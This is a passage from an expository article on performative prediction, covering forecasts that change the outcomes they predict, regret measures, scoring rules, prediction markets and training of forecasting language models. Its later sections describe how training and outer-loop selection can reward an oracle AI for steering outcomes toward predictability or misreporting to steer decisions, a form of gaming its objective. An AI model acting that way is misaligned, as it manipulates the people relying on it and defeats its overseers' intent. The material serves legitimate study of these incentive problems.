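| Response | Forecasts | E(p − ȳ)² | Cov(p, y) | Stability error | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defeating | 0.5 and 0.501 | 0.0000005 | −0.00025 | 0.0005 | 0.5 and 0.501 |
| f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Bank run | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 and 0 |

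In the bank-run example, both forecasts are fixed points, so the mixture is accurate and beats every constant forecast by at least 0.16. The mixture of 0.4 and 0.8, the earlier example of zero external regret, is perfectly stable but inaccurate. In each case, the mean squared prediction error equals the stability error plus the variance of the induced probability, which is the earlier decomposition of external regret applied to a mixture.

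In the self-defeating town, a higher forecast never makes a sellout more likely, so the covariance cannot be positive. Any mixture that is stable to within ε therefore has E(p − ȳ)² ≤ ε, so its forecasts must cluster around ȳ. This is possible only if ȳ is near 1/2. If ȳ were well above 1/2, for example, almost all the forecasts would be above 1/2 too, and almost no concerts would sell out.

Over 10,000 weeks, the running mean's forecasts have a root-mean-square distance of 0.0075 from 1/2 and a stability error of 0.0004, yet every forecast is wrong by at least 1/2. More learning cannot help, because reducing the stability error only moves the forecasts closer to the jump.

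Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model induces give no reason to doubt it. A newspaper that compared its record with every fixed forecast would find that none would have done much better. Measuring swap regret would reveal the newspaper's errors, but this theorem does not bound swap regret.

A stricter form of stability does limit the error when readers respond gently. Farina and Perdomo replace the difference in losses by its straight-line approximation. For the newspaper, their condition is that

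E[2(p − y)(p − u)] ≤ ε

for every alternative forecast u. If we choose u to be the average forecast, this becomes Var(p) − Cov(p, y) ≤ ε/2. Now suppose the slope of f never exceeds some c below 1. The covariance is then at most c Var(p), so

Var(p) ≤ ε/(2(1 − c)).

When ε is small, the forecasts must be close together. The mixture of 0.4 and 0.8 satisfies the stricter condition only if ε is at least 0.04, so this condition detects the error that ordinary stability misses.

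Farina and Perdomo prove that if the loss is strongly convex and smooth and ρ is at most 1, the average of all the models in such a mixture is a stable model, to within the same ε. This includes the borderline case ρ = 1, above which finding a single stable model becomes intractable. The theorem does not apply to the self-defeating town, where replacing the mixture of 0.5 and 0.501 with its average raises the stability error from 0.0005 to about 0.25.

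### Several forecasters

Suppose two newspapers forecast the same concerts and readers respond to both. For this setting, Farina and Perdomo define stability for a joint mixture, which draws a model for every forecaster at once. The mixture is stable to within ε if no forecaster could lower its own expected loss by more than ε by switching to a fixed alternative, scored on the data that the original models induced. If every forecaster runs a deterministic no-regret algorithm, we can form such a mixture by drawing a past round at random and using everyone's models from that round. This mixture is stable to within the largest of the forecasters' average regrets. The proof applies the argument for one forecaster to each in turn.

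The forecasters have to draw the same round. Suppose that two newspapers always print the same forecast, 0.1 in half of the weeks and 0.9 in the other half, and that both numbers are accurate. If the newspapers ever disagree, confused readers stay at home and the concert does not sell out. Each newspaper loses 0.09 a week if they draw together. If they draw separately, they disagree half the time, only a quarter of the concerts sell out, and each loses 0.25. A fixed forecast of 0.25 would lose only 0.1875 on those outcomes, so the mixture is no longer stable. Competing companies may have no way to coordinate their draws.

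Adhyyan Narang and colleagues earlier proved convergence to a single stable set of models, but only when the squares of the forecasters' ρ values add up to less than 1. With ρ = 0.3 each, that allows 11 forecasters but not 12. The new theorem has no such limit, but it does not guarantee convergence. In the earlier example of two halls whose forecasts circle the accurate pair forever, a separate newspaper for each hall would still produce a stable mixture if both newspapers used the running mean.

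### Responses that depend on past models

Readers may also respond to a newspaper's past forecasts. Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj studied a model of gradual adjustment in 2022. For the newspaper it would be

q_t = (1 − α)q_{t−1} + αf(p_t),

where α is now the speed at which readers adjust. Take the mild response with α = 0.1, and suppose the newspaper has printed 0.6 for years. If it switches to 0.9, the sellout probability is 0.609 in the first week and about 0.66 after ten weeks, on its way to 0.69. The same forecast thus induces different probabilities at different times.

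A model may not produce the same data when the forecaster uses it again, so a random draw from past models no longer has a clear meaning. Farina and Perdomo therefore define a *performatively stable sequence* of models as one whose average expected loss, on the data distributions that arose in each round, exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most an amount that tends to zero. Any deterministic no-regret algorithm produces such a sequence, no matter how the data depend on the history.

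This guarantee is much weaker than the one for mixtures. It is sublinear external regret with expected losses in place of actual ones, so it describes the newspaper's past forecasts but does not determine what to print next. It also evaluates the fixed alternative on the history that the newspaper's own forecasts created, even though readers might have developed different habits if the newspaper had printed that alternative from the start.

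In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy for choosing actions, and that policy can change how the environment moves from one state to the next. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the mixture approach to this setting without limiting how strongly rewards respond to the policy. Its global stability result requires the environment to have a "bounded transition range", which is a weaker condition than requiring similar policies to produce similar transitions.

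## Regret against the outcomes other forecasts would have caused

So far we have scored every benchmark on the outcomes that the newspaper's own forecasts caused. *Performative regret* compares the newspaper with a rival that prints a different number, and scores the rival on the outcomes that number would have caused. This measure rewards the newspaper for making concerts more predictable, and the forecast with the best score is usually not accurate.

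With a response function f, a forecast of p has an expected Brier loss of

L(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

Performative regret after T weeks is the sum of L(p_t) minus T times the smallest value of L. A forecast that achieves this minimum is *performatively optimal*. In the earlier comparisons, the variance f(p)(1 − f(p)) cancelled because the newspaper and its benchmark faced the same outcomes. Here it doesn't cancel, so the newspaper can lower its loss by being more accurate or by pushing the probability of a sellout towards 0 or 1.

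### Accuracy against score

Under the mild response, f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, the two aims already conflict:

| Forecast | Induced probability | Squared error | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.00276 | 0.23499 | 0.23775 |

The best-scoring forecast is 0.675, which is wrong by 0.0525. The accurate forecast, 0.6, loses 0.00225 a week more.

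A slight exaggeration lowers the expected loss because the error adds less to the loss than the drop in variance removes. If the newspaper prints 0.61 instead of 0.6, its error of 0.007 adds only 0.00005 to the expected loss. But the probability of a sellout rises to 0.603, which lowers the variance by 0.0006, about 12 times as much.

No forecaster can make both kinds of regret sublinear in this town. In any week, a forecast of p adds 0.4(p − 0.675)² to performative regret and 0.49(p − 0.6)² to expected regret against the induced probability. These add up to at least 0.0012 for any p, or 12 over 10,000 weeks. Over those 10,000 weeks, a newspaper that always prints 0.6 has a performative regret of 22.5, while one that always prints 0.675 has none. But the second newspaper's expected regret against the induced probability is 27.6 and keeps growing at the same rate, so by the equivalence theorem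 its average error cannot go to zero.

The conflict is larger when readers follow the forecast closely. If f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, the fixed point is again 0.6, with an expected loss of 0.24. But a forecast of 1 induces a probability of 0.96 and has an expected loss of only 0.04. The newspaper therefore minimizes its expected loss by forecasting a certain sellout, even though that forecast is 0.04 higher than the probability it induces.

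In the self-defeating town, low performative regret is easy to achieve and does not indicate accuracy. The best available forecast there is 1/2, so the running mean's performative regret over 10,000 weeks equals its external regret. Both are only 3.68, although every forecast is badly wrong.

### Searching for the best-scoring forecast

A newspaper that doesn't know f could treat each possible forecast as a slot machine with an unknown average payout. This is a *bandit problem*, in which a player learns only about the machine they have just played and loses money trying the bad ones. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that a forecaster learns more, because it sees the outcomes as well as its score. The newspaper knows the scoring rule, so it can calculate what any other forecast would have lost on the same outcomes.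 That forecast would have caused somewhat different outcomes, but the difference is limited if small changes in the forecast change readers' behavior only slightly.

Suppose the newspaper knows that changing the forecast by some amount changes the probability of a sellout by at most 0.3 times that amount. It prints 0.6 for long enough to learn that f(0.6) = 0.6. On those outcomes, a forecast at a distance d from 0.6 would have lost 0.24 + d². Its own outcomes can differ by enough to change this loss by at most 0.3d, so

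L ≥ 0.24 + d² − 0.3d.

For d above 0.3, this is more than the 0.24 the newspaper already gets, so the newspaper can rule out every forecast below 0.3 or above 0.9 without printing any of them. If it prints 0.75 next and learns that f(0.75) = 0.645, the same calculation rules out everything above 0.84. A standard bandit method that used only the score at 0.6 and a limit on how fast L can change would not rule out any forecasts, because its lower bound on L keeps falling with distance from 0.6.

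The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues repeats this elimination in phases:

1. It spreads a grid over the forecasts still in play.
2. It prints a grid value repeatedly, until it can estimate every forecast's loss on the resulting outcomes to within a set tolerance.
3. It discards every forecast whose lower bound is clearly above the best upper bound. This can remove grid values that it has not printed yet.
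4. When no grid values are left, it halves the tolerance and starts again with a finer grid.

It sometimes prints a forecast that it has already ruled out, because the outcomes still help it to judge the neighbours.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected performative regret is at most

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) s^(d/(d+2)).

Here s measures how strongly a change in the model can alter the loss through the data (0.3 for the newspaper), and d is now the *zooming dimension*, which measures how quickly the number of nearly optimal grid values grows as the grid gets finer. The √T term is the regret due to chance, and the other term is the regret from exploring how people respond. If readers ignore the forecast, s is zero and only the √T term remains, even for a model with many parameters whose loss varies sharply from one model to the next. An ordinary bandit method would still have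 to try models across the whole range.

For the mild response we calculate d = 1/2, which gives a rate of T^0.6. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound after 10,000 weeks is about 300. A newspaper that knew the fixed point and printed 0.6 every week would have a regret of only 22.5 over the same period, and the bound becomes smaller than the newspaper's regret only after about four million weeks. The algorithm may do better than its bound, but searching for the best score can gain little here. It can gain much more under f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, where accurate forecasts have a performative regret of 2,000 after 10,000 weeks and the bound is about 200. The bound is lower in this case because d is 0 when the best forecast lies at the end of the range and the loss rises steadily away from it.

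Jagadeesan and colleagues also achieve a regret rate of √T when a model shifts the data linearly, as when loan applicants adjust each item they report in proportion to the weight a bank's model gives it. None of these results cover responses that jump, because the method needs a known limit on how fast outcomes can change.

### How wrong the best-scoring forecast is

If the best-scoring forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1 and f is smooth, the slope of L must be zero there. For the Brier score this means

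p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2),

where f′ is the slope of f. An accurate forecast makes the left side zero, so it can be optimal only if f happens to be flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this for any twice-differentiable strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. If we draw f at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no fixed point with all probabilities above zero is performatively optimal.

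They also limit the error. Recall that H(q) is the expected loss of an honest forecaster when the true probability is q. For a yes-or-no event, the error of the best-scoring forecast is at most

|f′(p)| × |H′(p)| / |H″(p)|.

Under the Brier score the last two factors reduce to |p − 1/2|. In the mild example the bound is 0.3 × 0.175 = 0.0525, which equals the error. Dividing by 1 − 0.3 gives a bound of 0.075 on the distance from the fixed point, which also equals the actual distance.

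Before seeing the forecast, we can say only that the error under the Brier score is at most half the steepest slope of f, so at most 0.15 here. The limit under the logarithmic score is smaller, about 0.22 times the steepest slope. In the mild town, the best forecast under the logarithmic score is 0.666, with an error of 0.046, so switching from the Brier score reduces the error a little.

To find typical errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated straight-line responses under the Brier score. For two outcomes, they varied the fixed point and tried slopes from 0 to 1. For every slope up to 0.5, some fixed points produced errors as large as the bound allows. Above 0.5, the largest error shrinks as the slope increases, because the best-scoring forecast stays at 0 or 1 while f(p) gets closer to p. The largest error overall is about 0.25, at a slope near 0.5.

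For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear responses and found the best-scoring forecast for each. They dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the distance between the forecast and the induced probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared gaps, so moving 0.07 of probability from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.10.) The forecasts were 0.15 from the fixed point on average. Errors tended to be larger when the response was more sensitive (correlation 0.31) and when the fixed point was farther from equal probabilities (correlation 0.41).

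These numbers show that large errors don't require a contrived response. They are weak evidence of how large the errors would be in practice, because the responses don't come from real data and real readers may react much less than a random matrix implies.

### Choosing a different scoring rule

For yes-or-no events, the designer of the score can't change f′ but can reduce the bound by choosing an H whose curvature is large compared with its slope. If H′(p) is −e^(Kp), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K everywhere, and the error is at most the steepest slope of f divided by K. With K = 30, the best-scoring forecast in the mild town is 0.614, which induces a probability of 0.604. This reduces the error from 0.0525 to 0.01, and a larger K would make it as small as we like.

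The drawback is a very uneven score. With K = 30, the penalty for a given mistake is about 150 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, and 26 billion times as large at 0.9 as at 0.1. A newspaper on this contract would have little incentive to forecast accurately for concerts that are unlikely to sell out. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a strong guarantee has this defect. For a given sensitivity, the unevenness must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

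The exponential rule also lets the newspaper choose between fixed points. In the bank-run example, it gives the best score to a forecast near 0.9. The plain Brier score is no safer, since by our calculation its best forecast is that a run is certain. That forecast makes the probability of a run 0.946 and has an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.1.

With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given sensitivity. A yes-or-no forecast can only move up or down, and the rule can penalize both directions heavily. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and an honest forecaster's expected score is constant along certain curves inside it, like height along a contour line on a map. A forecaster loses little by misreporting a short way along a contour. Oesterheld and colleagues construct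 a response in which this misreport shifts the true probabilities towards a better score, by enough to outweigh the loss from misreporting. A rule could prevent this only if its contours bent sharply everywhere, but a contour large enough to surround a circle in the middle of the triangle must curve gently somewhere.

For weak responses, the unavoidable error in the construction is only about 0.013 times the sensitivity, while the guarantee for the Brier score with three outcomes is 0.82 times the sensitivity. A rule far better than the Brier score might therefore still exist.

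### When steering is the better choice

An example from Perdomo makes it less obvious that the newspaper should ignore performative regret and aim for accuracy. Suppose a concert sells out with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 1/2, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Every forecast is then wrong by exactly 0.01.

A newspaper that prints 0.5 half the time and 0.501 the other half passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast. The errors at the two values have opposite signs, so they almost cancel, and do so completely in the limit as the second value approaches the first. But its expected loss is about 0.25 a week, almost the worst of any forecast, while printing 0 or 1 would reduce it to 0.01. (Perdomo calls 1/2 the worst forecast, but 0.49 loses slightly more, 0.2501.)

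Readers of the first newspaper learn nothing, because every concert is close to a coin flip and the forecast is always close to 1/2. The second newspaper's forecasts are no less accurate, and they tell its readers almost for certain what will happen. Perdomo concludes that the older ideal of forecasts that merely match outcomes is incomplete, because a good forecaster in such a setting also has to use its influence, just as we forecast disease in order to prevent it.

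We find this a convincing argument against judging forecasts by calibration alone, but it doesn't show that a forecaster should minimize performative regret under the Brier score. That score rates an empty hall as highly as a full one, and would rate a student who is certain to drop out as highly as one who is certain to graduate. Perdomo notes that the loss can instead favour a particular outcome, for example by rewarding whatever raises graduation rates. Someone then has to decide which outcomes are good, and a forecaster rewarded for good outcomes has a reason to publish whatever forecast brings them about.

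### Many small traders

One way to make forecasts more accurate is to give each forecaster very little influence. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market in which each trader submits a forecast, the market publishes a weighted average, and readers respond to that average. Each trader is scored on their own forecast. In equilibrium, the error of a trader with a share w of the total weight is at most w times the single-forecaster bound. A trader with 1% of the weight takes the full scoring penalty for a misreport but moves the published forecast only a hundredth as much as a sole forecaster would.

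We can calculate the equilibrium for traders of equal weight in the mild town under the Brier score:

| Traders | Market forecast | Induced probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.6225 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.627 | 0.608 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.6045 | 0.6013 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.6004 | 0.6001 | 0.0003 |

One large trader is enough to make the result fail. If one trader has 90% of the weight and many tiny traders share the rest, the market forecast is 0.655 and the induced probability is 0.617. The tiny traders all correctly forecast 0.617, so a reader would do better following them than the market. But if many readers did this, the tiny traders would gain influence and the model would no longer apply.

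The result assumes that every trader knows f and forecasts once. Oesterheld and colleagues don't show that an equilibrium always exists, and they leave open what happens when traders forecast repeatedly. Colluding traders would also count as one large trader.

### Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

In 2025, Boeken and colleagues proposed conditional forecasting for their epidemic example. The forecaster gives a separate probability for each possible reaction to the forecast, to try to remove the feedback. This works when the reaction is a single decision that the forecaster can name. It is less useful to the newspaper, whose readers react in thousands of different ways.

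It also gives the forecaster a new way to cheat. Hudson (2024) explains the problem in *Joint Scoring Rules* with an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, which we can set in the town hall. The manager has two advertising plans. Plan A gives a 50% chance of a sellout and plan B a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the manager chooses A, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic loss is 0.69. If the forecaster instead claims that A has a 20% chance, the manager chooses B, and the expected loss is only 0.56. Only the forecast for B is scored, and that forecast was honest, so the lie never shows up in the record.

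Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this for a single forecaster if the manager always picks the plan that looks best. The manager could sometimes choose a plan at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but few managers would commit to running a plan they expect to fail. The manager could also let the forecaster choose the plan and share in the profit. The manager then has to put a value on every outcome, which is much harder for a government than for a town hall.

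Hudson proposes hiring at least two forecasters and paying each one the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. If a concert becomes more predictable, everyone's score improves and the differences stay the same, so nobody gains from steering the manager towards a predictable plan. The manager takes the more favourable forecast for each plan and picks the plan that looks best. If both forecasters claim that A has a 20% chance, either of them can switch to an honest 50%. The manager then chooses A, and the honest forecaster expects to beat the other by 0.22. Overstating B's chance also fails, because the manager chooses B and an honest rival beats the forecaster who exaggerated.

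Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager chooses the truly preferred plan and all forecasts for it are honest, and that only this kind of zero-sum competition achieves both. Forecasters trained this way were also more accurate in a toy environment. The main theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption when the manager is hiring them to find those probabilities. Forecasts for the plan that the manager rejects may still be somewhat dishonest.

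Zero-sum scoring can also help with ordinary public forecasts, although Hudson's theorem doesn't cover them. Suppose two newspapers forecast concerts in the mild town, readers respond to the average forecast, and each newspaper's forecaster is rewarded for the difference between its Brier score and its rival's. By our calculation, both newspapers print exactly 0.6 in equilibrium, whereas two traders scored separately would report 0.627. But a newspaper can also gain by moving the outcome away from its rival's forecast. In the bank-run example, if both newspapers print an accurate 0.9, either can outscore the other by switching to 0. The switch lowers the average forecast to 0.45 and the probability of a run to 0.41, which is closer to 0 than to 0.9.

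### Audits

An editor could also keep the Brier score and audit the newspaper's record. If a newspaper always prints 0.675 in the mild town, only 62.25% of the concerts will sell out. The difference reaches two standard errors only after about 340 concerts, or six and a half years of weekly forecasts. A newspaper that used many different numbers would take much longer to catch.

If the editor adds a fine of ten times the squared error to the Brier loss, the best forecast drops to 0.606 and the error to 0.004. The editor can't observe the squared error, but can use the unbiased estimate from pairs of concerts described earlier. If the editor dropped the Brier score and paid by this estimate alone, the variance would no longer affect the newspaper's pay, and its best forecast would be an accurate one.

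This doesn't help in the self-defeating town, where no accurate forecast exists. In the bank-run example, a newspaper passes the audit whether it prints 0.1 or 0.9, so it can print whichever suits it. To prevent that, the editor would have to check how the newspaper chose its forecast as well as how accurate the forecast was.

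## Which kind of regret machine-learning training reduces

In the mild town, the accurate forecast is 0.6 and the best-scoring one is 0.675. If the newspaper trains an AI model to forecast concerts, the training method determines which of these forecasts the model tends towards.

AI safety researchers care about this because of *oracle AI*, a proposed type of system that only answers questions. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that an oracle could be safer than a system that pursues goals on its own and still be useful. But people act on its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a highly trusted stock market oracle, whose forecast of rising prices could lead people to buy. If developers reward the oracle for accuracy, they also reward answers that make the world more predictable. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest oracles would forecast only what they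 cannot influence. For other forecasts, they prefer training that doesn't reward the oracle for changing the outcome.

### Two slopes for the same forecast

Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast of 0.6 in the mild town, where f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, and wants to improve it by gradient descent on the Brier loss. It can calculate the slope of the loss in two ways.

The first way treats the outcome as fixed. The slope of (p − y)² at 0.6 is −0.8 after a sellout and 1.2 otherwise. Sellouts have probability 0.6, so the expected slope is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0, and the forecast doesn't move on average. For any forecast, the expected slope is 2(p − f(p)), which produces the pull towards f(p) described earlier. Programmers call this a *stop-gradient* because the calculation ignores p's effect on the outcome.

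The second way differentiates the expected loss L(p), which includes that effect:

L′(p) = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

At 0.6 the first term is zero and the second term is 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06. Gradient descent therefore raises the forecast even though it is already accurate.

| Forecast | Slope with the outcome fixed | Slope of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.06 |
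| 0.675 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The first slope corresponds to regret against the induced probability, and the second to performative regret.

A learner can follow the second slope without knowing f. In *policy-gradient* reinforcement learning, the model draws its answer at random, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast of either 0.59 or 0.61, chosen with equal probability. The expected losses are 0.24064 and 0.23944 respectively, so training favours 0.61. If the probability of a sellout were 0.6 in both cases, the losses would be equal. Treutlein and Hudson note that Q-learning, which estimates the average score of each possible forecast, also leads to the best-scoring forecast.

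This effect is small compared with the random variation in each score. We calculate that the difference in average score between 0.59 and 0.61 reaches two standard errors only after about 100,000 concerts. If the newspaper tries 0.5 and 0.7 instead, about 2,000 concerts are enough.

Not every policy gradient rewards influence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model assigns probabilities to several options and draws one. The reward is 1 if the drawn option is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that option. On average, the update is exactly half a gradient step on the Brier score. By our calculation, if the newspaper publishes the probability and keeps the drawn option private, this method still moves the forecast towards f(p). The random draw doesn't change what readers see, so training never compares the effects of two published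 numbers.

### The backward-facing oracle

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong discussed a *backward-facing oracle*, which answers with whatever best fits past outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a version that takes one gradient step each week on its average loss over all past outcomes. Under the Brier score the update is

next forecast = p_t − 2α(p_t − ȳ_t),

where α is the step size and ȳ_t is the share of concerts that have sold out so far. With α = 1/2, this is the running mean. The forecast cannot change past outcomes, so the slope has no term for influence.

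Treutlein and Hudson prove that if f is continuous and the forecasts converge to some p* strictly between 0 and 1, then p* is a fixed point. The proof has three steps:

1. If the forecasts converge, the steps between them shrink to zero. Since α is constant, the slope of the average past loss at the current forecast must also tend to zero.
2. After a long time, most past forecasts were close to p*. Since f is continuous, most past outcomes had a probability close to f(p*). The expected slope at p* therefore tends to 2(p* − f(p*)).
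3. Both limits describe the same slope, so f(p*) = p*.

For other proper scoring rules, the slope in step 2 is also multiplied by the rule's curvature at p*, which must be nonzero. The argument also requires continuity, because without it the running mean can converge to a value that is not a fixed point, as it does to 1/2 in the self-defeating town.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the forecasts converge, and it covers an oracle that gives a single number. An oracle with more inputs can learn patterns that its own forecasts created. For example, if it forecasts runs on numbered banks, and most of the early runs happen by chance at even-numbered ones, it may then forecast 0.9 for even numbers and 0.1 for odd ones. Both forecasts are fixed points of the bank-run response, so later data will confirm that even-numbered banks are riskier, even though they are riskier only because of the forecasts.

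### How an outer loop restores the incentive

Developers usually try several versions of a learning algorithm with different settings, such as step sizes, and keep the one with the best results. Treutlein and Hudson point out that this search can undo the effect of a stop-gradient if it selects by total score.

For example, suppose newspapers in many mild towns learn only from past outcomes, and each forecasts the running mean plus a fixed boost b. Each forecast settles at (0.42 + b)/0.7, which is 0.6 with no boost and 0.675 with a boost of 0.0525. If an owner compares total losses after 10,000 weeks, the boosted newspapers' losses will be 22.5 lower on average. Luck could easily hide this difference between two towns, where its standard deviation is about 20, but it would be clear when averaged over 20 pairs of towns. The owner could avoid favoring the boost by testing every candidate forecast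 on outcomes that none of them had affected, where a boost only adds error.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the effect of an outer loop in simple simulations. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance in the next round. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. When the researchers added *population-based training*, which repeatedly replaces the worst 20% of a group of learners with copies of the best 20%, the learners often did. Larger groups and more frequent replacement made the behavior more common.

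In a second test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to give up half a point in the current round to gain a full point in the next. Training rewarded only the current round, so the intended behaviour was never to make the sacrifice. A plain policy gradient learned this, but adding an outer loop of population-based training often reversed it. Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without an outer loop. Its past choices were correlated with its current ones, so the sacrifice appeared to raise the current round's reward.

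Rewarding only the current round would not solve the newspaper's problem, because a published forecast affects the outcome that determines its own score.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected its users' interests and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that others received the benefits of their actions. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well for the recommender. These experiments establish that selection can restore the incentive, but not how large the effect would be in a modern forecasting system.

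### Language models trained to forecast

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and on 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model received news headlines from before a chosen date and wrote down a probability. Its reward was minus the Brier loss. The outcomes were already known, so the forecasts could not affect them. The model went through the questions once, in order of time, and Turtel and colleagues then tested it on 1,265 later ones:

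| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency after sorting the forecasts into bins (ten here). Training improved both measures, but market prices were still much better.

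The model's regret against the market was about 49, meaning its total loss was that much higher than if it had reported the market price each time. Apart from luck, its regret is at least as large against the true probabilities given everything known at the time, including the price. Its mean squared error relative to those probabilities is therefore at least about 0.039, which means a typical error of at least about 0.2. The calibration error of 0.062 is much smaller because events with the same forecast can have very different probabilities.

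Turtel and colleagues also found that details of the update affect calibration. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method, the model gives several answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group average. The standard version then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. With this version, 39.3% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without the division. Turtel and colleagues explain that the division weakens the penalty for large errors.

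Suppose a group contains the forecasts 0.59 and 0.61, and the concert sells out with probability 0.6. If it sells out, 0.61 has the lower loss by 0.016. Otherwise, 0.59 has the lower loss by 0.024. These differences cancel when weighted by their probabilities. Dividing by the standard deviation makes them the same size, which in effect turns the Brier score into the improper linear rule. The forecast then drifts towards 1, because 0.61 has the lower loss 60% of the time.

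GRPO without the division also avoids rewarding influence in this example. If the newspaper published the group's average, 0.6, and the town reacted to it, both forecasts would still be scored against the same outcome and their differences would still cancel. Hudson's zero-sum scoring works for the same reason. The newspaper result is our own calculation for a simple case, and none of the experiments here tested it.

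In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 questions based on news articles, again with known outcomes. The model names an answer and gives a probability q that it is right. It earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the model reports q honestly, its expected reward is q², so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns on average only 0.01 more than giving no answer. A model trained on this reward alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore added one point for each right answer, which reduced this to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on q, so reporting honest probabilities is still optimal. Rewarding only right answers made the probabilities so poor that always reporting q = 0 would have scored better. On 302 questions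 from May to August 2025, the final model scored better than OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b.

The forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training used about 10,000 resolved questions and a Brier reward. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the model's score rises from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where higher is better and a constant forecast of 18.8% scores 22.3.

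Han and colleagues trained three small models on events that had not happened yet. Each evening, the models searched the web and forecast about 500 events due the next day. The system stored the forecasts and calculated the Brier rewards once the outcomes were available. It discarded questions that still had no answer, about 36% in one five-day period. After eight days of training, Han and colleagues tested each day's version of the models on the same 500 questions. Brier scores and calibration had generally improved. The models could look up prediction markets, so they may have improved partly by making better use of other people's forecasts.

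*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that resolved questions may already appear in a model's original training data, a problem this design also rules out. But the design doesn't test whether publishing a forecast changes the outcome, because the system stored its forecasts for training rather than publishing them. A forecast couldn't have affected many of the events anyway, such as the next day's temperature in Dallas.

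If outcomes don't respond to the forecast, f′ is zero and the two slopes are identical. The measured improvements therefore show that training on a proper score can improve forecasts of fixed outcomes, but they can't show whether a model would learn to steer outcomes that do respond. The claim that language models with published forecasts would learn to do this remains a prediction from theory.

### What the theorems leave open for neural networks

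The regret bounds for gradient descent assume that the loss is convex in the numbers the algorithm adjusts. The Brier loss is convex in the forecast, but training a neural network adjusts its weights, and the forecast is a complicated function of those weights.

The guarantee can fail even for a network with only two weights. If the weights are a and b and the network forecasts p = 1/2 + ab, the slope of the loss is 2(p − y)b with respect to a and 2(p − y)a with respect to b. If both weights start at zero, both slopes are zero, so training never changes the weights and the network always forecasts 1/2. If every concert sells out, its loss is 0.25 each week, while weights with ab = 1/2 would have no loss, so its regret grows linearly. Developers avoid this problem by starting from random weights, but the convex proof still doesn't apply.

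A developer can instead measure regret directly. If the model forecasts each question before training on it, the developer can compare its losses with those of any fixed forecast or market price on the same questions. Low regret measured this way is good evidence about the model's performance on those questions, even without a theorem.

It is less clear that training reduces regret on new questions. The earlier results for later cases apply to a version of the model drawn at random from all the saved versions, and they assume that people respond as they did during training. But developers usually deploy a single version, and the news keeps changing. Treutlein and Hudson add that even if training rewards the right behaviour, the model may pursue a different objective on new questions.

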